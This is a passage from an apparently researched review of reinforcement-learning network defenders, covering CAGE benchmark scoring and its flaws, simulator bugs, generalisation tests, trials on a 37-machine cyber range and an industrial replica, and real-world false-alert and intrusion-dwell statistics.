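The comparison included plain PPO and potential-based reward shaping, a standard technique that adds λ[γΦ(o′) − Φ(o)] to each reward. Φ rates how safe the network looks, and λ sets the strength of the shaping. The added terms largely cancel out over an episode, so if Φ depends on the true state, they speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Here Φ depended on the defender's observations instead, and Bates and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the method can work under partial observability. The table gives scores after 300,000 steps, using the best of three values of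 λ for shaping.

| Challenge and attacker | PPO alone | Reward shaping | Language-model advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Advice helped most at the start. In CAGE 2 after 100,000 steps, the advised defender lost 61 points against B-line and 99 against Meander, while plain PPO lost 90 and 140. By the end of training, the gaps had shrunk to 3.6 and 1.8 points. Foley and colleagues' specialists, trained for ten million steps, lost about 13 and 18. This kind of advice therefore seems to reduce the amount of training needed, which would be more useful in a slow environment of virtual machines than in a fast simulator.

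The language model's contribution to the gain is harder to determine. The advised defender's bonuses depended on the reward breakdown, and so on the hidden state, while the shaping baseline had only the defender's own observations. The system also gave a full bonus for Restore on any newly taken machine that the model had failed to mention, and Martinez and colleagues wrote different instructions for the model depending on which script was attacking. A comparison with a fixed rule that gave the same bonus for restoring any newly taken machine, using the same breakdown, would show how much the language model adds.

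## What do scores in a simulator show about a defender?

A CAGE score is the average number of points a defender loses over many episodes against attackers that the organisers wrote. A large gap between two scores can distinguish a good defender from a bad one. Small gaps are often noise, and defenders with similar scores can treat the network's users very differently. A good score also means less if the simulated network, attackers and users don't closely resemble real ones.

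### How the organisers produce a score

In CAGE 2, a defender plays 1,000 episodes of each length (30, 50 and 100 steps) against each attacker. The organisers average the scores for each combination of attacker and length, then add up the averages. A perfect total is 0. The attacker that does nothing seldom affects the total, so the total usually depends on the other six averages. Every episode starts afresh, so the defender plays the first 30 steps at all three lengths. Those steps, when the attacker is still establishing itself, make up half of the steps that count towards the total.

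The winning entry, CARDIFF, scored −54.57. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the second-place entry, a team of policies that vote on each action. It scored −57.14, and the entries in third, fourth and fifth place were within half a point of it. *Beyond CAGE* reports a 95% confidence interval of ±0.59 for its entry's score with the organisers' fixed random seed, and much more variation when the seed changed, so the order from second to fifth place means very little.

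CAGE 4 uses 100 episodes of 500 steps, with a newly generated network each time and a single attacker script. The evaluation program fixes the seed that sets up each episode but not the seed for the defender's own choices. A trained policy usually draws its actions at random from learned probabilities, so the same defender can score differently on the same episodes. When Rice and colleagues ran identical copies of KEEP, the graph-based team, on the same 100 episodes, the averages differed by up to 14.9 points. About 89% of the variation between episodes came from KEEP's own random choices and their consequences.

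If the scores of the top two CAGE 4 teams vary as much as KEEP's, each team would need to play about 1,500 episodes before the small gap between them could be distinguished from chance. More episodes would not remove the variation between training runs, which was much larger when Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP.

### Different behaviour behind similar scores

The CAGE 2 score penalizes restoring a machine but not killing processes on a clean one. Wolk and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake, as well as actions aimed at machines the attacker could not reach, and averaged the counts per 100-step game.

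| Defender | Total score | Restored a clean machine | Killed processes on a clean machine | Acted on an unreachable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting team | −57.14 | 0.23 | 1.40 | 4.72 |
| Policy trained on each attacker in turn | −69.91 | 0.28 | 6.27 | 3.66 |
| Single tuned policy | −73.44 | 0.60 | 1.81 | 11.04 |
| Two-level policy | −120.15 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the score nor the count of mistakes is enough on its own to judge a defender. All four defenders rarely made the mistake that lost them a point, but they differed a lot in how often they made mistakes that lost them nothing. The second and third defenders in the table have similar scores, but the second killed processes on clean machines more than three times as often, which could interrupt somebody's work on a real network. The two-level policy made the fewest of these mistakes but had by far the worst score, because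 it spent too much time only monitoring.

The reward tables in the CAGE 4 rules omit the one-point penalty for each Restore order. Rice and colleagues worked out how much of each team's loss comes from this penalty. Their figures imply the following split, in points lost per episode against the standard attacker.

| Source of loss | KEEP | Expert team |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for Restore orders | 78 | 37 |
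| Everything else | 110 | 99 |
| Total | 187 | 136 |

About four fifths of the expert team's 51-point lead comes from ordering fewer restores. Ordering fewer is a real advantage if the extra restores were needless, but the penalty is the same whether the restored machine was clean or compromised. Treating the whole lead as a measure of how well each team kept the attacker out would overestimate the difference about fivefold.

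A defender's score can change even when the actions carried out in the simulator do not. Rice and colleagues switched off the expert team's check for defenders that are still busy. The simulator carried out the same actions at every step, but the team lost 146 more points per episode because it was penalized for Restore orders that the simulator discarded.

Claypoole's 2025 study tracked individual events, not just scores, in CAGE 2 episodes played by two of the submitted defenders. These defenders usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps of the break-in. This is more useful to a network's owner than a total score of −57 because it describes how long an intruder has to do damage. Some important actions had no effect between 40% and 99% of the time, so a defender can score well while wasting many of its actions.

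Replacing the score with some other single number would not solve the problem. The percentage of restores that are correct, for example, means little without the number of restores. In another of Rice and colleagues' tests, 65% of one rule-based defender's restores were correct by KEEP's own criterion, compared with 46% of KEEP's. But the rule-based defender lost 333 more points per episode than KEEP, mostly because it sent far more Restore orders, including many to defenders that were busy.

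### Faults in the simulator

A defender can also score well by adapting to mistakes in the simulator's code. The CAGE 2 organisers fixed two such mistakes in August 2022, a month after the competition closed. One had made break-ins fail on two of the user machines, and the other had made the defender's first observation show every machine as scanned. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, trained the winning design on both versions and could match its published scores only on the competition version.

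| Attacker | Steps | Competition version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line (direct) | 30 | −3.47 | −4.23 |
| B-line (direct) | 50 | −6.41 | −7.60 |
| B-line (direct) | 100 | −13.76 | −15.99 |
| Meander (exploring) | 30 | −5.64 | −5.62 |
| Meander (exploring) | 50 | −8.69 | −8.89 |
| Meander (exploring) | 100 | −16.60 | −17.00 |

The total falls from −54.57 to about −59.3. That drop is larger than the four points between first and sixth place in the competition, though the other entries would presumably have scored lower too. Nearly all of it comes against B-line, which probably gained from being able to break into the two machines.

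Researchers also reuse old scores in later comparisons. Le and Stadler compare their belief-based defender with CARDIFF, using CARDIFF scores that almost exactly match those from the competition version of the simulator. If they ran their own defender on a repaired version, the comparison understates its lead over CARDIFF against the B-line attacker.

Two years later, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found more faults in CAGE 2 and published a corrected version:

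- Some actions did not do what their names promised. The simulator mistook one kind of decoy for another, and the defender could not remove a third kind once it was in place.
- Only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine.
- The defender's observation sometimes failed to register a break-in, so some machines had a much lower detection rate than others.

According to the project's notes, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, the simulator always reported Remove as successful, even when it had not evicted the intruder. The notes also specify that the defender should see every scan and about 95% of break-ins.

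Missed intrusions are realistic in themselves, since real sensors miss things. But nobody had documented which machines were harder to watch, so a defender could learn to restore those machines more often without anyone knowing why. The false success report is worse for a defender that relies on it, because the defender would leave the intruder in place and move on. The penalty fault lets a defender ignore some intrusions without being penalized.

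Emerson and colleagues do not report how these later repairs changed the leading defenders' scores. They did check MiniCAGE, their much faster rewrite, against the full simulator, using three simple rule-based defenders and the two attackers. The average scores matched within the standard error, with a correlation of 1.00. One of the rules does nothing and loses around a thousand points, so the scores are far enough apart to correlate strongly even if the two versions differed in detail. The agreement within the standard error is better evidence, but the check included no learned policies, which are the most likely to exploit small differences.

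### A leaderboard without users

The CAGE 2 description includes user agents that set off false alerts. In *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response*, Nyberg and Johnson (2024) report that the official evaluation leaves these agents out, and say they knew of no earlier research that had used them. The omission was easy to overlook, since even Wolk and colleagues' account of their second-placed entry describes the users as a source of false positives.

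Entrants therefore had no ordinary users to confuse with the attacker. The defenders still had to cope with missed break-ins and with not knowing which attacker they faced, but a defender that treated every report of a break-in as genuine would seldom have gone wrong. An operator can learn almost nothing from the leaderboard about how these defenders would respond to the false alarms that dominate real alert queues. In a much smaller CybORG network, Contractor and colleagues found that the defender's losses grew four to five times when they switched a user on, so leaving users out could easily change which defenders look best.

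### What happens when the network or the attacker changes

Wolk and colleagues were among the first to test CAGE defenders outside their training conditions. They altered the network in three ways. In one version they exchanged the names of four user machines, and in another the names of two servers. These two are the original network with different labels, apart from details such as which operating system each named machine runs. In the third, they gave the attacker extra routes from the user machines to the servers. The table shows total scores.

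| Defender | Original | User machines renamed | Servers renamed | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting team | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Policy trained on each attacker in turn | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Single tuned policy | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Two-level policy | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

(The paper prints −166.2 for the voting team on the renamed user machines, but its six averages add up to −140.9.)

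The voting team, the best on the original network, lost about three times as many points after two servers swapped names. Doing nothing and restoring any machine with an alert both scored within a few percent of their original results on every altered network, so the networks were no harder to defend. Each position in the CAGE 2 vector belongs to a particular machine, and the learned policies had memorised what to do for each position. Their decoys also worked less well, because a decoy works only on certain operating systems.

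Extra routes did much less harm. Wolk and colleagues consider adding routes the more realistic change, since an organisation usually knows what its machines run but not every path between them. This suggests that a defender can cope with a modest gap in its map, but that a mislabelled inventory, which sometimes happens, would do much more harm.

Another test used a new attacker, made by loosening one of Meander's rules. Meander never breaks into a machine a second time unless its last attempt failed, while the new version picks any machine it knows about, including those it already holds. This wastes turns, and a network with no defender lost 794 points to it, compared with 972 to Meander. Most of the learned defenders nevertheless did worse against the weaker attacker. The voting team's loss rose from 19 to 27 points and the single tuned policy's from 23 to 38. The two-level policy's loss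 fell from 58 to 42, perhaps because it had adapted less closely to Meander. All of them still did far better than the simple rule-based defenders.

Nyberg and Johnson later tried to remove the dependence on position by turning the CAGE 2 observation into a graph. They trained a graph network on a version with 13 nodes, counting routers, and tested it without further training on versions with 10 to 16 nodes. For comparison, they trained a separate standard network for each of the seven sizes.

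The best graph defender scored −113, compared with −78 for the specialists and −2,104 for untrained networks. These scores are summed over attackers and episode lengths and averaged over the seven networks. Another graph defender lost no points in 31% of its episodes, compared with 39% for the specialists. The general policy therefore performs somewhat worse than the specialists, but it works on networks of different sizes.

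Each specialist took about 4 minutes to train and each graph network about 40, so training all seven specialists took less time than training one graph network. In a fast simulator, an operator who knows about a change in advance could just retrain a specialist. The graph network is more useful when the change is unexpected or training is slow.

Nyberg and Johnson also had to simplify the game by removing the decoy actions, because whether a decoy can run on a machine depends on facts that the standard vector encodes only through the machine's position in it. Some of what agents specialised for CAGE 2 seem to know about defence therefore applies only to its particular list of machines.

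In *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025) kept the full set of actions and let their defender see each machine's open ports, malicious files and connections. They trained it on the original network and then added or removed user machines. Its median score stayed close to that of policies trained on each network separately, but bad episodes, in which the attacker stops the operational server, became more common on the networks that differed most from the original. The simulator also produced connections that its own configuration file did not allow. The defender kept working despite them, but the researchers did not measure how much disturbance it could take.

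Their episodes lasted only 30 steps and the attacker was always Meander, which is an easy test because Meander needs time to reach the important machines. In the organisers' baselines, a defender that did nothing lost 39 points to Meander in 30 steps and 972 in 100. Neither graph study varied the rate of false alerts, so it is unknown how these defenders would cope with a busier office than the one they trained for.

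### What to report besides the score

In 2026, Hicks and colleagues set out evaluation guidelines that address many of these problems. They ask researchers to train each defender several times from different random seeds and report confidence intervals, which security papers often omit. Repeating the test episodes measures only one trained policy, so it is not a substitute for repeating the training.

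One proposal is to supplement the reward with independent measures taken from the simulator's true state: how often the attacker hit each machine, which machines it reached and what kind of attack it used. Researchers should also report where the defender acted most and which actions it preferred. The argument is that training pushes a policy to raise its reward by any means available, so a high reward mainly shows that training worked. Using the hidden state this way is legitimate because only the evaluator sees it. Recording times would also be useful, since a list of attacked machines may not distinguish an intruder that holds a server for two steps from one that holds it for fifty.

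Rice and colleagues found that the standard CAGE 4 evaluation program saves the defenders' actions and observations but not the reward at each step or the true state. A function that should break the reward down by machine fails when called. Because of these problems, they had to build their own recorder.

They also ask authors to state which release of a defender they ran, how it sampled its actions, what counted as a correct recovery and which attacker it faced. None of the five published comparison tables they examined gives all four. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a 20-point gain comes from a better defender or from running the old one differently.

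### Measuring the cost of not seeing

None of these measures separates a defender's poor decisions from its poor view of the network. A fully informed defender could help to do that. Let V_full be the best average score possible for a defender that sees the true state, and V_partial the best possible from observations alone. The cost of not seeing is

C = V_full − V_partial

and it can't be negative, because an informed defender could always ignore the extra information. Researchers can only measure trained defenders, which fall short of the best possible by some amounts e_full and e_partial. The measured gap is therefore

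C − e_full + e_partial.

If the informed defender is badly trained, the gap will understate the cost. If the ordinary one is, the gap will overstate it.

Wolk and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much limited information lowers a defender's score. They trained a CAGE 2 defender that received observations without errors and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, only 2.4 points better than their voting team and slightly worse than CARDIFF, which had neither advantage. In 100-step games it lost about 4 points fewer than the voting team against Meander, but 3.4 points more against B-line. The informed defender must have been further from its own optimum against B-line than the voting team was, and they had trained it with mostly default settings. Limited information may well lower scores only slightly in CAGE 2, as one would expect without users and with 95% of break-ins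 visible, but this comparison can't establish by how much.

For CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues wrote a rule-based defender that reads the true state. Going by their percentages, against Wrecker, their more damaging attacker, it loses about 840 fewer points per episode than KEEP and nearly 570 fewer than the expert team. Only part of these gaps comes from not seeing the true state, since neither KEEP nor the expert team had trained against Wrecker.

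When an informed rule could order occasional machine restores against the standard attacker, KEEP's score improved by 12.5 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero, and the expert team's by 3.3, which is not distinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that seeing the attacker helps little in CAGE 4, because an informed defender could also close a link before an attack crossed it or leave a user alone after a false alert.

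A cleaner measurement would require training two defenders with the same method, budget and attackers, giving only one of them the true state, and repeating the experiment with several seeds. Le and Stadler's study of an industrial plant came closest, though its defender started with a model of the attacker's strategy.

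## Do the results hold on real machines with users on them?

The results hold only in part. Learned defenders can run on networks of real software, but in the largest test so far they disrupted ordinary users too much to be useful. In that test, with users present, the automated defenders left the network worse off than no defence in five of six comparisons.

Hicks and colleagues identify two gaps between a simulator and a real network. The virtualisation gap is the difference between simulated and real machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap lies in the translation between the network and the learning agent, which turns logs into observations, actions into commands, events in continuous time into steps, and the owner's goals into a reward. They consider realistic users as important as realistic attackers, because a defender trained without users may learn to stop attacks in ways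 that badly disrupt normal traffic.

Few researchers have measured either gap. Nyberg and colleagues found only a handful of earlier studies that both trained and tested learned defenders on networks of virtual machines, all with fewer than ten hosts. One had four hosts and no users besides the attacker, and its write-up doesn't mention false alerts. Nyberg and colleagues trained their own agents in a simulator and used virtual machines only for testing, because the two million training steps the agents needed would have taken nearly two years on the virtual machines, at 30 seconds each.

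### An attack on 37 machines

The test ran on Crate, a cyber range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network had 37 virtual machines, mostly running Windows, and imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, orders spare parts and stores salary records. Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal web pages on a schedule. A simulated administrator sometimes logged in to other machines remotely and ran commands on them, which an intruder with a stolen password might also do.

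The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses among real attack techniques. Each run lasted two hours, roughly the time Lore needed to reach its goals unopposed. In its "Guided" setting, Lore ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more techniques available.

Every 30 seconds, the defender could power off a machine, block a machine's traffic to and from other subnets, or wait. It could not clean a machine or reverse its own decisions, so a mistaken shutdown lasted until the end of the run.

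An outside party had rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Once Lore had administrator access to a machine, the defender lost points equal to the machine's confidentiality and integrity ratings at every step. It lost the availability rating for each step the machine was off, and half of that for each step its traffic was blocked. For an office computer, the defender lost 7 points per step if the attacker took it, 5 if the defender switched it off and 2.5 if the defender blocked it. Leaving aside any further spread, switching off a clean office computer was worthwhile only if the chance that the attacker would otherwise take it was above 5/7, or 71%. Blocking it was worthwhile above 36%, provided the block kept the attacker out.

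### Turning logs into observations

In the simulator, each step the attacker took directly produced an observation. On the range, Nyberg and colleagues had to build a way to turn attacker steps into observations, starting from Wazuh, a standard monitoring system. Its software on each machine reported an event whenever a log entry matched a rule. They used Wazuh's default rules and added 586 from Sigma, a public collection. The rules covered network packets as well as Linux and Windows logs.

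They then matched these rules by hand to steps in a model of how attacks progress. The model has 49 steps, such as trying to exploit a vulnerability, and 11 of them could be matched to alerts. An alert counted only if it identified something in the network, such as a machine, an address or a user account. A separate tool listed the machines and accounts. The two sources formed a small database of facts, such as that a machine is a file server, that it belongs to a particular subnet, or that someone seems to have tried to modify it. Every 30 seconds the system added any new matches and kept the old ones, so the database served as the defender's memory.

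The agents received each machine's type and connections but not its name, so a single policy could handle networks of different sizes. Removing a random subset of three minor machines before a run made no significant difference, but this was a mild test because the Guided attacker would have ignored those machines anyway.

To decide which rules to match, Nyberg and colleagues ran Lore and the simulated users for a week and linked most of the alerts to an attack step, whether Lore or a user had caused them. This made the defender less likely to miss Lore but more likely to react to users. It also tuned the translation to the attacker they later tested against, so a different attacker might set off rules they had left out.

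They measured the resulting false alerts by running the network with no attacker and no defender. On average, each attack step was falsely reported in 1.7% of time steps without users and 3.3% with them. Over the 240 time steps of a two-hour run, that is about four false reports of each attack step without users and eight with them. Roughly half of the noise therefore came from the machines themselves, usually from Windows processes such as the built-in antivirus or from the mail server.

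### What each defender lost

Nyberg and colleagues compared two learned agents, a rule-based agent and a defender that did nothing. The rule-based agent reacted to every alert it had a response for. One learned agent trained on perfect observations, and the other with 1% false alerts and 1% missed alerts. The four defenders played 134 runs in total. Five people with experience in log analysis also defended the network once each, using Wazuh's dashboard and a web form that sent the same two commands. The table gives average losses in the runs with users, where lower is better.

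| Defender | Guided: from the attack | Guided: from the defence | Guided: total | Exploratory: from the attack | Exploratory: from the defence | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Rules | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned, without noise | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned, with noise | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
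| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

All three automated defenders limited the attack, but the rules and the agent trained without noise switched off or blocked so much of the network that they did worse against both attackers than no defence did. The agent trained with noise did better than no defence only against the Exploratory attacker, and its results there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745 points.

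The agent trained without noise was the worst defender in every setting, with or without users. Every alert it saw in training was true, and unlike the rules, it could also act on a machine because of alerts about neighbouring machines. It waited 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the rules and 94% for the agent trained with noise.

Training with noise therefore improved scores by thousands of points, even though the noise was only a rough guess and the false alert rate measured with users was about three times the rate in training. This was a harder test than the 2023 noise experiment, in which Nyberg and Johnson trained and tested each defender at the same error rates, because it shows whether such training still helps when the error rates differ from those in training.

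Against the Guided attacker, adding users roughly doubled the losses of the rule-based defender and the agent trained without noise, and raised the loss of the agent trained with noise from 3,214 to 5,812. Most of the increase came from extra defensive actions, but Lore also did more damage against the first two defenders, perhaps because it had more time while they dealt with false alerts. Users made much less difference against the Exploratory attacker, which scans the office computers itself and sets off the same sort of alerts as users do.

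These figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm the agents would do when nobody is attacking. Against the Guided attacker, users added about 2,600 points of defensive losses for the agent trained with noise, the best of the learned agents. An unopposed Guided attack causes losses of about 2,900 points. If users provoked the same response without an attacker, this agent would do almost as much harm in every quiet two-hour period as that attack does. Nyberg and colleagues report no runs with users and a defender but no attacker. Such runs would be the most useful addition to the study, since real networks spend most of their time in that condition.

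How bad the result looks depends on the ratings, which favoured keeping machines running. Going by the averages, the agent trained with noise would break even against the Guided attacker with users on the network if harm from attacks counted 3.4 times as much, relative to harm from defence, as it did in the ratings. Without users, it would need to count only 1.25 times as much. An owner who cares much more about stolen data than about interrupted work could reasonably prefer the agent, but that preference would have to be much stronger with users on the network.

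### Why people did better

People lost far fewer points than any automated defender that acted. Nearly all of their advantage against the Guided attacker came from leaving machines alone, and they let Lore do slightly more damage than the automated defenders did. Against the Exploratory attacker, they did well at both limiting damage and leaving machines alone. The two people who faced it lost 3,133 and 2,617 points, compared with almost 11,000 for an undefended network.

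Against the Guided attacker, though, people barely did as well as no defense at all. The three who faced it lost 2,372, 2,999 and 3,497 points, and only one of them did better than an undefended network. The averages are rough because they come from five people with one run each, but a gap of thousands of points between people and the best agent is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to tell whether people judged the evidence better or had more of it. They could read the alerts in the monitoring dashboard, while the agents got a database in which Nyberg and colleagues had reduced hundreds of rules to 11 kinds of attack step. An alert from an administrator's scheduled work and one from Lore might have become the same fact in that database, even if a person could tell them apart by their text. Giving some of the people only the agents' database would separate the two explanations. If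 their losses rose to the agents' level, better observations would be a more promising remedy than better learning.

### What the simulator left out

Nyberg and colleagues are unusually frank about what went wrong, and much of it concerns things the simulator had no way to represent:

- The system assumed that every defensive command worked, but some failed, for example because Wazuh's queue was full. The defender's records then showed a machine as disabled when it was still running.
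- The first version of the blocking command also stopped the machine from sending alerts. The defender would cut off a suspicious machine and then hear nothing more from it, whatever was happening there.
- The simulated users could originally turn machines on, so they undid the defender's shutdowns. Nyberg and colleagues removed this ability, though real users would have it.
- A configuration mistake left Lore's starting machine without monitoring software. In the simulator a defender could shut the attacker out completely, while on the range it could neither see nor touch that machine.
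- Another mistake meant that connections to other subnets never appeared as attack steps, so the defender missed every one of them.
- For several rounds Lore itself was malfunctioning. The researchers credited the defenders for its weak performance until they compared them with the defender that did nothing.

After discovering the last fault, the researchers began each day with an undefended run to check that Lore's attacks still succeeded. Several of the faults were errors in setting up the experiment, but a defender on a company's network would also run into full queues and machines without monitoring. The study didn't measure how many attack steps went unreported, apart from the connections that never appeared.

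Other researchers can't rerun the experiment, because Nyberg and colleagues can't share the network or Lore. They have published the logs and much of the code, so others can at least check the translation from alerts to attack steps.

### A plant where the researchers measured the sensors first

Learned defenders did much better in Le and Stadler's industrial study, where a belief-based defender performed nearly as well as one that could see the true state. In the study, an attacker works its way from a plant's office network to the controllers of two water tanks. The defender can reset a control-room computer, a tank's process or the whole system. A reset reboots the component and changes its address and passwords, so the attacker has to start again on that component.

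The defender trained in a simulator for about an hour on a laptop-class processor and was then tested on a replica of the plant. Training took 50,000 episodes of 100 steps, which would have lasted more than four and a half years on the replica at 30 seconds a step. Even testing one defender against one attacker there for 20 episodes took about 17 hours.

The test used three attackers. One took the shortest route to the tanks, one explored the control room first, and one avoided components that the defender had just reset. The belief-based defender did somewhat worse on the replica than in the simulator. Le and Stadler expected this because they had optimised its policy for a model that only approximates the replica.

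This defender probably transferred better than the agents on the Swedish range for two reasons. First, Le and Stadler had recorded 14 days of traffic on the replica, with the same kinds of attack and routine activity, and the simulator drew its observations from those recordings. The agents on the range trained with no noise or with a guess at it. Second, needless responses lost far fewer points in the plant. Resetting a computer needlessly lost the defender 2 points once, while a tampered tank lost 10 points at every step. On the range, a mistaken shutdown kept losing points until the run ended, so a defender that responded too readily would have scored better in the plant than on the range for that reason alone.

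The replica is also simpler than a working plant. Its office clients and engineers generate traffic at random and independently of one another, whereas real staff start work at the same time and run the same job every Monday. In the model, the attacker and defender act at the same instant and their actions take effect immediately. The model also doesn't account for whether a reset is safe for the physical process. Le and Stadler plan to include such safety limits in a test with an industrial partner.

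To copy the method, a plant would first need the measurements. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that only 45% of respondents to a June 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS monitored industrial systems, connected devices and other non-traditional equipment even partly through their security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a network's alerts.

### Trials on physical equipment

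Britain's Ministry of Defence has funded a large programme on autonomous cyber defence through its research laboratory, Dstl. By August 2024 it covered twenty of the more mature projects, most of them still in simulators. One project, a "first aid" agent for places without a security specialist, had reached physical equipment. The agent trained in a simplified simulator and then defended a test network of servers, laptops, sensors and a small robot against a live attack.

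When the attacker set up a hidden channel for sending commands, the agent dismissed the first alert and then blocked that connection. It blocked more of the machine's traffic when the machine began scanning the network, but when the attacker started guessing passwords, it again blocked only the connection involved. The researchers judged these actions comparable to a human defender's. Blocking one connection is much less disruptive than switching off a machine, so a false alert would do less harm here than on the Swedish range. But this was a demonstration, and the published results include no count of false alerts or interruptions to legitimate work.

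Other projects tested imperfect sensors only in simulation. In a model of a ship's control systems, a team of defenders still won more than 95% of the time when a quarter of the alerts never reached it. This shows some tolerance for missed alerts, but too many false alerts are a different problem. The programme's researchers said later simulations should add realistic false positive rates, among other things. They also said the largest network that any of their trained defenders had successfully defended had about twenty machines, and they expected that agents would need to handle far more information and actions on real networks.

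### How often real alerts are false

Real security teams receive many false alerts, but nobody has a single reliable figure for the share. The most quoted figure, 99%, is one interviewee's estimate in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres. Other practitioners' accounts varied widely. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were.

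Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of these alerts were what analysts called "benign triggers", where the rule matches what it should but the activity has a legitimate reason. One shop's website set off an alarm for a database attack every time it sold a drop table, a kind of folding furniture, because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data. A more accurate sensor wouldn't help, because the analyst has to know what the shop sells to recognize the alert as harmless.

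This matters for learned agents in two ways. First, simulators such as CybORG generate false alerts at random, so an agent trained there cannot learn that one harmless cause keeps producing the same alert. An agent trained on the shop's own records could learn it, and might then need fewer interruptions than a random-noise simulation suggests, but it would also learn to ignore a real database attack that looked like a furniture sale. Second, some causes change too fast to learn. One analyst described a surge of unfamiliar traffic that the networking team couldn't explain, which came from a new security tool nobody had mentioned. Analysts find such things out by asking people, which none of the agents described here can do.

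The newest survey on the subject, *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), is broader but less precise. It reports that 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. When asked how often they met false positives, 42% chose "frequently (41%–80%)" and 20% chose "very frequently (>80%)". It is unclear what these ranges are percentages of, so the answers are best read as showing how strongly respondents felt about the problem. If four in five alerts really are false, a typical alert has a 20% chance of being real. An agent facing the Swedish range's trade-offs shouldn't switch off an office computer because of one such alert, since doing so was worthwhile only above 71%.

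Yang, Iyer and Wang obtained 115 million alerts that one operations centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. The centre confirmed 11 successful attacks in that period. Even if each attack had set off a thousand alerts, only about one alert in 10,000 would have come from a successful attack. Failed attacks also set off genuine alerts, so this figure understates the share that an analyst would call real.

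None of these figures can be used directly in a simulator, which requires separate rates for how often harmless activity and attacks trigger each sensor. Nyberg and colleagues' 3.3% is the right kind of number, but it comes from scripted users on one network.

The surveys give more evidence on whether organisations would let an agent act. Before thieves stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target in 2013, a malware detector raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore passed it on, but the Minneapolis team ignored it. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the tool could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's staff had switched that function off. They add that most operations centres avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt business. In Lemon's survey, only 13% had fully automated their response, down from 16% the year before, and Lemon attributes the fall partly to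 caution about false positives.

### How long real intruders stay

Intruders often go unnoticed far longer than any experiment lasts. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security company's investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days. At 30 seconds per step, 14 days is about 40,000 steps, while a run on the Swedish range lasts 240. An intruder with that much time could space out the alerts it triggers so widely that a defender with a short memory would never connect them.

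These figures cover only intrusions that someone discovered and Mandiant investigated, so the longest-lived ones are probably missing. They also measure detection, whereas most learned defenders only choose responses to alerts that other tools have raised. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of Mandiant's cases, and an outsider or the attacker told it in the other 48%. In that second group, a learned defender could have shortened the intrusion if people had overlooked existing alerts, but would have had little information to act on if there were none. Mandiant's totals don't separate cases with overlooked alerts from cases with no alerts.

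Some cases clearly belong to the second group. Mandiant found attackers hiding in routers and other devices that can't run normal monitoring software. Intrusions using one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. The unmonitored machine on the Swedish range was an accident, but it is one of the experiment's more realistic features.

The strongest argument for automated defenders is speed. Many criminal groups now break in and hand the access to another group, which does the serious damage. Mandiant puts the median time to this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. In Lemon's survey, 43% of organisations said they typically contained a confirmed threat within minutes or faster, and 38% said they needed hours. An agent that checks for alerts every 30 seconds would usually be too late to prevent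 the hand-off, but it could still act well before most people.

Mandiant advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, because a minor infection may soon become a major one. An automated defender that treated every alert this way would behave like the rule-based agent on the Swedish range, which did worse than no defence in every setting. Malware alerts are probably more reliable than the average alert in that test, and whether the advice is safe to automate depends on how much more reliable they are.
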